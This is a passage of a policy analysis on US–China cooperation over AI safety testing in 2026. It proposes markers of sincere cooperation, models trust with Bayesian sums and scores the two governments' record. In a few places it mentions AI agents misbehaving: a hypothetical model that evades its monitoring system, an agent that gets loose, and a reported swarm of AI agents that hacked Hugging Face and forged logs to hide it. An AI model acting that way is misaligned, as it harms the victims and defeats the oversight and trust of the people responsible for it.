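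These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. Historians and campaigners remember them because something notable followed, whether a treaty or a scandal, and anyone choosing them today knows how they ended. Fewer books cover technical exchanges that led nowhere. The seismic project and the joint experiment are also hardly independent evidence, because the American–Soviet thaw of the late 1980s shaped both.

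### Where AI is different

The nuclear exchanges worked as well as they did because each side had physical evidence that the other could not suppress. An underground nuclear explosion of 150 kilotons, for example, registers on seismometers all over the world. Testing a dangerous AI model leaves no such trace. From outside, a data centre running the test may look much like one running an ordinary business, and the owner can delete the results.

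In this respect AI looks more like biology. Much of the work happens in ordinary buildings, the same equipment can serve good or bad purposes, and outsiders depend heavily on what the owner chooses to declare. Models with published weights are an important exception. For other models, the Soviet declarations are an uncomfortable precedent, because exchanging AI test results without access to the models would also depend on the owner's honesty.

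Pausing AI would probably also be much riskier than pausing nuclear tests, which would make it a more convincing gesture. A country that stopped nuclear tests for 19 months still had thousands of working warheads, and its rival's newest design could not make them useless. A 19-month pause in AI would be about four times as long as the gap the British institute found between open Chinese models and closed frontier models on cyber tasks.

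Governments owned the bombs and the test sites, while private companies own most frontier models. Kennedy could order a stop to American atmospheric tests. A president who promised China the test results for a company's unreleased model might need the company's consent or a new law, and Beijing would have to judge the company's intentions as well as the president's. But private groups can work with a rival country directly. Cochran's group had a station running in Kazakhstan six weeks after signing its agreement, while the two governments were still arguing about how to measure explosions. AI companies or independent researchers could perhaps move as quickly, but a government that dislikes such a project can delay it by restricting visas, as the Soviet seismologists discovered.

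## What follow-through would tell sincere from empty cooperation

In 1986, an American official judging Soviet intentions saw plenty of cooperation, some of it misleading. Officials judging an exchange of AI tests will have the same difficulty unless they decide early which acts would change their minds. They should look for *follow-through*, meaning observable conduct after an exchange that is much more likely from a sincere power than from an exploitative one.

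### Choosing the evidence in advance

An act is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a sincere power is more likely to do it than an exploitative one, as the sceptics' argument implies. Heuer (1999) gave CIA analysts a version of this rule in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. He compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. He advises analysts to ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true, and to set aside any evidence that fits all of them.

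Heuer also wants analysts to write down beforehand what would change their minds, because they will then find it harder to explain an awkward event away. For shared testing, that means naming an act and a date, such as China giving the United States test results for an unreleased model by 30 June 2027. A prediction that China will "engage constructively" is too vague to be proved wrong. Without a date, hopeful officials could wait forever and suspicious ones could give up after a month.

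A government that publishes its markers of sincerity shows a sincere rival how to reassure it, but also shows an exploitative one what to fake. This matters mostly for markers that require little sacrifice. If a rival has to delay its best model to meet a marker, the delay is real even if the rival only wants to look sincere.

### What a power reveals about its own models

Disclosing a test result that hurts one's own developer is good evidence of sincerity. If Washington told Beijing that a leading American model had evaded the system meant to monitor it, the company could lose customers, and Americans who want limits on AI would have a new argument. A government that means to keep racing would rather avoid both. The officials who received the result would know about it, but outsiders would know only if the two sides published their findings.

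Some damaging results are easier to share than they look. A report that a model can break into a power grid also shows off the sender's capabilities, so a government hoping to intimidate its rival might be glad to send it. A report that a developer can't control its own model is harder to use that way. A government may also enjoy embarrassing a company it dislikes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI, the American testing centre, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. That White House would have minded sharing bad news about Anthropic less than bad news about a company it favoured.

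Testing *the strongest unreleased model* is more demanding. Unless it wants to frighten its rival with its lead, an exploitative power will especially want to hide how far ahead it is, so it would rather share results on models that anyone can already buy. It is difficult to check that no stronger model exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats proof that evaluations are authentic as one of three aims for an agreement, but assumes that the major powers already have substantial political will to cooperate. Such proof is therefore hard to use as an early test of whether that will exists.

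A simpler check is to wait for later releases. If Beijing declares in March that model A is China's best, and in June a Chinese company releases a much stronger model that it was already using internally in March, the declaration was wrong. The innocent explanation is that Beijing didn't know about the stronger model.

Failing to find a hidden model is weak evidence that none exists. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, American intelligence reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see any sign of a test if India was hiding its preparations.

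A government can also report *an incident before its rival finds it*. It could do so through the notification system that Lim and Kok describe for AI incidents that threaten national security. An exploitative power would prefer to hide an accident that showed poor control, or a weakness it might use later. Once the incident becomes public, outsiders can compare the date the developer found out with the date of the report.

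However, sincere and insincere powers would both report some incidents. If a Chinese AI agent got loose in an American electricity company, Beijing would want Washington to know that it wasn't an attack, whatever Beijing planned to do in the AI race. Reporting an accident that never left a Chinese laboratory would be better evidence of sincerity, because China could safely have said nothing. A missing report is weaker evidence, since developers sometimes overlook their own incidents, as Anthropic did with one of its break-ins.

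### What it does with the findings

Delaying a release because of a shared finding is probably the most convincing sign of sincerity, because the power gives up some of the lead that an exploitative power would be trying to gain. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but it is much harder to tell why it waited, because companies also delay models when they are short of chips or the product isn't ready.

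In the earlier invented example, 40% of sincere powers would delay a release and only 2% of exploitative ones would, a ratio of 20. Now suppose that any release also has a 30% chance of slipping for ordinary reasons, and that outsiders can't tell one reason from another. They will see a delay from

1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%

of sincere powers and

1 − 0.98 × 0.7 = 31%

of exploitative ones. The ratio falls to less than two, and the best marker becomes a rather poor one.

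The two sides could restore most of the value of shared testing by agreeing beforehand which test results would delay a release, and for how long. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If they agreed on this, outsiders could compare each release with the agreed requirements. The requirements would also help outsiders judge a company that changes a release, for example by adding a safeguard, since the company can easily credit a shared test for a change it had already planned.

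Governments can also give the work *technical staff, a budget and legal authority*. Outsiders can see much of this in budgets, job advertisements and laws. But an exploitative power also has reasons to want skilled, well-funded testers. The American order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and Asia Society expects the National Security Agency, which both attacks and defends computer networks, to insist on a major role. Part of a growing testing budget could be going into cyberweapons.

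Giving testers the legal power to stop a release is more revealing, because a country that meant to exploit the cooperation would risk having to obey its own testers. But it also matters what that power is for. China's internet regulator already requires security assessments from developers of large language models, but it also polices public opinion. If it blocks a model for criticizing the Communist Party, that doesn't show it would block one for helping to design a pathogen.

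Laws of this kind have an advantage over most gestures between rivals because they are domestic. *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, argues that domestic choices often build trust better than foreign policy does. Such choices can reveal a state's intentions without leaving it open to exploitation, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. For example, when Gorbachev let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile in December 1986, Washington could do little to take advantage of it.

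A law against releasing models that could help to design a pathogen would protect a country's own people even if its rival never passed one. A sincere power could therefore pass such a law even while trust was very low. It would still lose out if its rival released such models and gained customers or military advantages from them, so the argument works best for abilities that nobody wants widely available.

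### How the exchange develops

As an exchange moves from sharing methods to sharing results to granting access, each side exposes more, so a power that joined only to exploit the other has more and more reason to stop. Outsiders might follow the exchange's progress through published agendas, joint reports and lists of participants. They should judge each side by what it shares, not by what it requests, because a sincere tester and a spy would both ask for access. Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, and that Washington can easily read this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

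An offer of access can mislead too, because it may give up nothing new. Some Chinese companies already publish their models' weights for commercial reasons, so an official offer to let Americans test those models concedes nothing. An exchange may also stall without bad faith on either side. American officials could share their methods for testing cyber skills only if someone was willing to declassify them, and a sincere president might well refuse.

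Continuing to take part during a political quarrel is weaker evidence of sincerity than China's past suspensions of other talks might suggest. A government that attends for the intelligence, as the former officials in Chow's article recommend, has good reason to keep attending during a quarrel, when the information is most useful. Continuing to send results after, say, a new round of chip restrictions would be stronger evidence, because an exploitative power would be tempted to withhold them as punishment or leverage.

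The two sides should specify in advance which kinds of dispute count as a test of their cooperation. Otherwise they could treat any quiet month as a success and any minor cancellation as a betrayal. Sincere leaders may also feel obliged to suspend public meetings to satisfy angry voters or party colleagues while their technical staff stay in touch privately, and only the participants would know that contact had continued.

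The last of the eight markers, drawn from Osgood's strategy, is *taking a further step before the other side has answered the first*. An exploitative power that shares something to get a return will usually wait for that return before sharing more. Taking a second step without an answer is the kind of risk that Kydd expects trustworthy states to accept more readily. If the government announces its steps, as Osgood advised, anyone can check the dates.

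The second step has to leave the government worse off if nobody reciprocates. Publishing a monitoring method that its own companies wanted others to adopt would not count, nor would an offer timed for a summit and dropped a week later. Jointly building verification tools probably wouldn't count for much either. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that every country would benefit if others adopted the same verification technology, so even a power that meant to keep racing might join.

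### Signs that the exchange is helping the race

Two other markers concern the legitimizing effect of the exchange more than anyone's sincerity.

One sign of empty cooperation would be officials citing the exchange as a reason not to limit AI. Such statements would be easy to find in speeches, testimony to Congress or Chinese state media. But officials who oppose limits already have other reasons. In September 2026, before the two governments agreed on their dialogue, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Later that month, when Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a November ChinaTechNews report.

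More speeches like these would show only that Washington wants to win, which is already clear. A sign of harm would be officials starting to argue that limits are unnecessary because experts from both countries now compare their tests. The evidence would be stronger if an official who had previously supported a limit changed sides and gave that reason. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the exchange contains no promise to slow down, but this is a sign of harm only if such a promise was on offer and the exchange replaced it.

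The other is *release pace or computing growth rising after the exchange*. Both were rising already, so only a change in the trend would count. Computing power is an especially slow indicator, because a data centre that opens in 2027 may result from a decision made in 2024 or 2025, before the talks began in late 2026. New orders for chips and electricity would change sooner, and outsiders can find some of them in company accounts and planning applications. Cheaper chips or a surge in customers could also explain a jump in orders. The exchange would be a more plausible cause if companies or their investors mentioned it when explaining their plans.

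### Evidence that looks better than it is

An exploitative power could sign either of the statements issued after the September summit. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "by" November 2026, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would hold one "in" November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise say nearly the same thing. The different names do not prove bad faith, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

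A missing communiqué is equally poor evidence of a government's sincerity. After the May 2026 summit, Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no statement. Asia Society takes this as an early sign that the two governments' institutions were not equally ready, which doesn't show whether either government was sincere.

The number of meetings is a poor measure of sincerity, though it is easy to collect and usually goes up. It can even rise because the two sides are getting nowhere. One meeting at which somebody admits that a test failed reveals more than ten at which delegates read out prepared statements. Announcing a means of communication is also easier than using it honestly. Kelly and colleagues note that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi had met in September.

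*Shared vocabulary* has some practical value because testers need to agree on what counts as a failure, but it is close to worthless as evidence of intentions. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of AI. It is hard to imagine any government, sincere or exploitative, objecting to that phrase.

### When a sincere power can't deliver

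A government may want to follow through but be unable to, an important possibility that the division into sincere and exploitative powers leaves out. Heuer warns that people are poor at thinking of all the explanations for what they see, and foreign governments can easily miss this one.

Asia Society describes an *expertise-authority gap* in both countries, meaning that the people with power over AI lack the knowledge to test models, and those who have it mostly can't act on what they find. CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the American government, but it doesn't license models or control their release. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably have seen that as concealment.

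China's foreign ministry represents the country in international talks on AI, but it can't direct the agencies that regulate, fund or police the technology, so a Chinese diplomat could sincerely promise test results and then fail to get them. China's counterpart to CAISI is a network of institutions that does no testing itself, although several members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, so the United States may have made it harder for China to send some of its best testers.

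Turnover in government makes sincerity even harder to judge. The channel the two governments opened in Geneva in 2024 did not survive the change of American president. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the talks and no agency with technical skill and authority was there to keep them going. The new administration may also have cared less about the subject. Beijing would have had trouble telling which explanation was right.

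Some more invented numbers show how weak institutions should affect a rival's judgment. Suppose Washington thinks China is equally likely to be sincere or exploitative, and that a sincere China would deliver certain results by the deadline 80% of the time and an exploitative China 20% of the time. If China misses the deadline, the chance that it is sincere falls from 50% to 20%. Now suppose that half the time some bureaucratic muddle prevents delivery whatever China's leaders want. A sincere China then delivers only 40% of the time and an exploitative one 10%. After a missed deadline, the chance that China is sincere is

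0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4.

The failure is now much weaker evidence of insincerity. But if China does deliver, the chance that it is sincere rises to 80% in both cases. A rival should therefore judge a disorganized government mainly by what it manages to do. It should also set realistic deadlines. Asia Society expects a workable arrangement to take at least one to two years, so almost everyone would fail a test that required access to models within six months.

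An exploitative power could use this as an excuse, keeping its testing office weak on purpose and blaming the bureaucracy. Observers can test that excuse by looking at how quickly the same government acts on something it cares about. In mid-2026, while CAISI's public reports were on hold, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. It would therefore be hard to blame an American failure to organize a testing exchange entirely on a shortage of officials who can act fast.

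Another check is whether a new team restarts an exchange that the change of staff interrupted. If it does so within a few months, the interruption was probably just turnover. If it has the staff and authority to restart the exchange but lets it lapse, the government may have changed its mind, which is the type shift that Patell and Guest worry about. The rival would then be right to trust the government less, even if it had judged the previous one correctly.

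### Which markers reveal the most

Any ranking of these markers is a judgment, because rival powers have exchanged too little for anyone to measure how each kind of government behaves. The order also assumes that the rival can confirm the act took place. For example, testing the strongest model would rank several places lower if the rival had no way to rule out hidden models.

| Marker, from most to least revealing | What could produce it without sincerity |
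|---|---|
| Delaying or changing a release under a rule agreed beforehand | A commercial delay that happens to fit the rule |
| Testing the strongest unreleased model | A wish to intimidate |
| Disclosing a result that hurts a favoured developer | A leak that was coming anyway |
| Giving testers the legal power to stop a release | Censorship, or a power that nobody uses |
| Reporting an incident that the rival would have missed | A wish to look honest before a larger deception |
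| Taking a further step before the other side answers | A step that costs nothing |
| Moving from methods to results to access | Models whose weights are already public |
| Continuing to share through a political quarrel | A wish to keep gathering intelligence |
| Adding testing staff and money without authority | Military or commercial use of the same skills |
| Communiqués, meeting counts and shared vocabulary | Almost any motive |

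## What the United States and China have done so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had set up an official dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models. Official statements and press coverage from that autumn still describe the exchange as a future step, so the record mostly covers how the two countries agreed to talk.

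### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the two governments recognized a need for formal talks on AI, and six months later their officials met in Geneva. Asia Society reports that the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

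MacCarthy and Schonander identify the two Americans as Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, and describe the meeting as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy officials. However, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists China's science ministry, industry ministry, planning commission and internet regulator as supporting agencies. Some of the people who knew about testing therefore had a part in the dialogue, but diplomats were in charge.

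In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the overall relationship, somewhat like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw it as a specialized channel for managing risk. A government that mainly wants calmer relations can count a friendly meeting as a success even if neither side learned anything about testing models.

Accounts differ even on what the officials discussed. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, whereas Singer writes that the Americans had come to talk about extreme risks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, calls the results modest.

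In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the 2026 talks began, Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

Xiao notes that more than two years then passed without another official dialogue on AI. According to the news site Domino Theory, within hours of returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked an order that had required developers to give the government their safety test results before releasing a model. The US government thereby gave up its claim to some of the results it might one day have shared with China.

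### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef and poultry, and does not mention AI. But according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, the two leaders had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it.

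Expectations for the first meeting were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

By early September the American side had a longer list of topics to raise. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reported that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and to complain that Chinese companies were copying American models. One proposal would have given companies, rather than governments, the main role in any exchange by asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent AI-directed attacks.

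Reuters expected these to be the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI, but a White House official denied that such a meeting was planned for the middle of the month. The talks held in New York on 20 September were trade talks that also covered AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and met Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily published a report on the talks from Xinhua, China's state news agency, as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Despite the headline, the report has only one sentence about AI.

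Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, met separately with China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina around the start of the month, and called the meeting "great". Reuters' sources thought both men might join the AI talks, but Xinhua names neither among those in New York.

### Two texts from Washington

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the first official texts on the dialogue from both governments. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council and foreign ministry both published the Chinese text, which the ministry titled *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

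The passages on AI match closely, apart from the small differences in name and date already described. Each promises a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits". Neither mentions testing, names anyone responsible or defines an incident.

The two governments' texts disagree on one point that anyone can check. As Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's text never uses the term.

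AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta. The list also states that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that this emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability more durable. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which includes his comment, describes the Chinese statement as short on details.

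Both governments then explained the dialogue's purpose to their own audiences. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Beijing was more positive, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Neither government described the dialogue as a way to slow AI development.

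### Testing, chips and Shenzhen

The first public mention of testing came on 10 November, in a speech Bessent prepared for a New York dinner. The Straits Times quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue.

Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered overseas data centres, where Chinese customers had been able to rent computing power they could not buy.

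Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a hug at the airport and quotes Trump telling Xi that with the two of them in charge, "we are never going to have a problem." They differed more on AI, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

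Back in the United States, Bessent named a different result as one of the trip's major achievements. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own. That is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent didn't say how it would be checked, and a military can have a human approve whatever the machine recommends.

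### Has anyone exchanged a test?

The two governments probably did not exchange documents on AI testing in November, or at least not publicly. On 10 November Bessent still described an exchange as something he expected. In the Reuters account of his interview ten days later, he discussed weapons, chips and trade, but not testing. Officials could have exchanged documents privately, or in late November without attracting much notice. It is also unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the "next exchange" that both governments had promised for November, or whether specialists met separately.

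Even the promise was modest, since Bessent mentioned only methods, not results or access to models.

Neither government has said publicly who would do the testing. Bessent leads the talks for the United States, but the American testers work outside his department, mainly at CAISI. Domino Theory reports that the administration has cut staff at agencies that would be involved in testing. Trump's June order created a voluntary testing process that covers only closed models.

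It was uncertain who would lead the Chinese side. Reuters' sources mentioned Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's policies on technology, AI and chips, as an alternative to He Lifeng, who negotiates with Bessent on trade. Ding's involvement would have suggested more interest in the technology. The reviews that China's internet regulator has required since 2023 are about content, while state-backed institutes separate from the regulator test for extreme risks.

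If each side sent the officials who review models before release, they might have little to compare, because the Americans check whether a model can break into a network and the Chinese check whether a chatbot will say something politically forbidden. A useful exchange would need to include China's technical institutes. *China US launch AI dialogue* quotes a Chinese scholar who considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and asks for narrow projects, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and parallel exercises that simulate an AI emergency.

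### An alert channel without a threshold

The incident channel is further along than the exchange of tests because both governments have agreed to it in writing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. At the pre-summit talks, the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as threats to national security, but the published texts don't include that limit or specify who would send a message, who would answer it or how quickly.

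A July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face shows why the threshold matters. Nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked the company and tried to cover their tracks by forging logs. If a similar swarm had hacked a Chinese company, American officials might have treated it as a private company's security problem and sent no alert. Chinese officials who later traced the agents to American software could have taken the silence for concealment.

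A rule requiring an alert whenever an agent crossed the border without authorization would avoid that argument, though it might produce too many trivial alerts. Requiring alerts only for damage to power, water, hospitals or banks would produce fewer, but would not cover the Hugging Face case.

### The record against the markers

The scores below cover the period from the September summit to early December. "Not observable" means a government could have taken the step without outsiders knowing, or that it is too early to measure.

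| Marker | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying or changing a release under an agreed rule | Not met | The two governments have announced no rule |
| Testing the strongest unreleased model | Not observable | Any shared results would probably stay private |
| Disclosing a result that hurts a favoured developer | Not observable | The same |
| Giving testers the legal power to stop a release | Not met | American testing is voluntary, and China's mandatory reviews concern content and predate the talks |
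| Reporting an incident that the rival would have missed | Not observable | Neither side has said whether anyone has used the channel |
| Taking a further step before the other side answers | Not met | Neither side has announced a step of its own on testing |
| Moving from methods to results to access | Not met | Sharing methods is still only an expectation |
| Continuing to share through a political quarrel | Not observable | The leaders met despite the chip controls, but there was no known sharing to continue |
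| Adding testing staff and money | Not met in the United States, not observable in China | American agencies have lost staff |
| Communiqués, meeting counts and shared vocabulary | Met | Three leaders' meetings since May and two matching texts, though not a shared name for AI |
| *Sign of harm:* officials cite the exchange as a reason not to limit AI | Not met | They oppose limits on other grounds |
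| *Sign of harm:* faster releases or computing growth because of the exchange | Not observable | Too early |

The two governments have clearly satisfied only one marker of sincerity, frequent meetings between their leaders, and it is the least revealing one. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes the treasury secretary calling these meetings "historic in their frequency".

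The failures don't prove much yet either. The table covers only ten weeks, and Asia Society expects a workable arrangement to take at least a year. Suppose that 20% of sincere powers and 15% of exploitative ones would have shared test methods by now. If Washington began with a 30% chance that China is sincere, seeing no exchange would lower it only to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 29%.

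If China still had not shared methods by the end of 2028, that would be much stronger evidence against its sincerity. If 95% of sincere powers and 85% of exploitative ones would have shared methods by then, the chance that China is sincere would fall to 13%.

The AI dialogue has not been unusually slow for these two governments. They agreed to it in May and held the first discussion four months later. The Board of Trade, which they created at the May summit, took about six months to hold its first meeting, by video on 13 November, even though both sides plainly care about trade. The comparison will become more useful in 2027. If the board is cutting tariffs by then and the AI dialogue still has no named testers, a shortage of officials will be a weak explanation for the delay.

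### Do the chip controls show bad faith?

Washington announced the November controls three days before the leaders met, although Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the controls could test the limits of the détente.

They are still weak evidence that the United States is exploitative. A sincere power that still doubts its rival has every reason to protect its lead. Suppose that 60% of sincere American governments would have tightened the controls, and 90% of exploitative ones. If Beijing began with a 30% chance that Washington was sincere, it should now think

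0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 22%.

That reduces trust, but not by much. The same is true of Chinese companies' alleged copying of American models. Each shows that a country is racing, which nobody doubted, but is much weaker evidence of whether that country would stop if its rival did.

Washington could give better evidence of its sincerity by stating what would lead it to relax the controls. An exploitative government would avoid offering terms that China could meet. Bessent has given no such terms in public, but his silence is ambiguous, because a sincere government that followed Sheehan's advice would also refuse to trade chips for safety work.

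Some evidence suggests that chip controls and the talks are separate policies. Different departments run them, and Bessent had spoken of differences between his Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. The controls also followed a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia that put pressure on the administration regardless of its views on China's safety testing. Washington still licenses sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip to China, although Bessent says few orders have come.

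Safety testing is hard to keep separate from export controls in practice, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers those controls. Chinese experts who came to compare tests could be meeting with colleagues of the officials who had just cut off their companies' access to computing power.

### What each view makes of the same record

The United States left AI out of its May fact sheet, agreed to a dialogue and a channel in September, and was talking about testing and military restraint by November. This growth may be a reason for optimism, but most of these were joint announcements by two leaders who wanted a successful summit. In Osgood's approach, one side takes a risk and the other responds. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thinks easy steps can build mutual trust, but the easy step he had in mind was farm trade, and he gave AI and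 chip controls as examples of contentious issues.

A sceptic could argue that both powers are exploitative, and the record fits that theory well. Each gets a friendlier relationship, a way to avoid accidental conflict and perhaps some intelligence, and neither has given up any models, chips or development time. The first months of a sincere effort would have looked the same, so the sceptic should say now what evidence by, say, the end of 2027 would count against the theory.

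The evidence so far best supports the case for cooperation without trust, though it supports the channel more than testing. Bessent says the dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and a message about a stray AI agent could do that even between enemies. But Sheehan's approach depends on technical people asking each other hard questions, and the officials known to have discussed AI in New York were tariff negotiators.

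Official rhetoric supports the critics who think cooperation legitimizes the race. In June, Bessent, who would lead the safety talks, named falling behind China as his country's greatest danger (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In his November speech he presented the dialogue as a way for the two nations to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". This is close to what the critics fear, because it makes testing part of racing responsibly. After Shenzhen he went further and made safety a reason to go faster, calling a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

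The two governments had also endorsed the Carolina Principles around the start of September. This G20 document discourages AI-specific laws and recommends relying on existing rules except where a problem is new. China already has several AI-specific regulations, so its own practice is somewhat at odds with the document.

Still, none of these statements cites the testing exchange as the reason to reject a limit. The administration opposed regulation long before the dialogue began, and the Carolina Principles also predate it. A new model may have moved Washington towards safeguards in 2026. Domino Theory attributes the June order on testing to the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5, whose skill at finding security flaws alarmed officials. Nothing China had said or shared was involved, which gives some support to the idea that fear of the technology can change policy while trust stays low.

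### Miami in December

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will have to divide their attention between AI, the unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The meeting is very unlikely to produce an AI treaty or pause, and another statement in favour of human control would add little.

Some smaller announcements would be more useful. The two governments could name the agencies that will exchange test methods, set a date for the first exchange, and publish a short list of incidents that must trigger an alert. These promises would be specific enough for outsiders to tell if either government broke them, which has not been possible since May. They would not prove that either government is sincere, because a power that meant to exploit the other could also agree to them.
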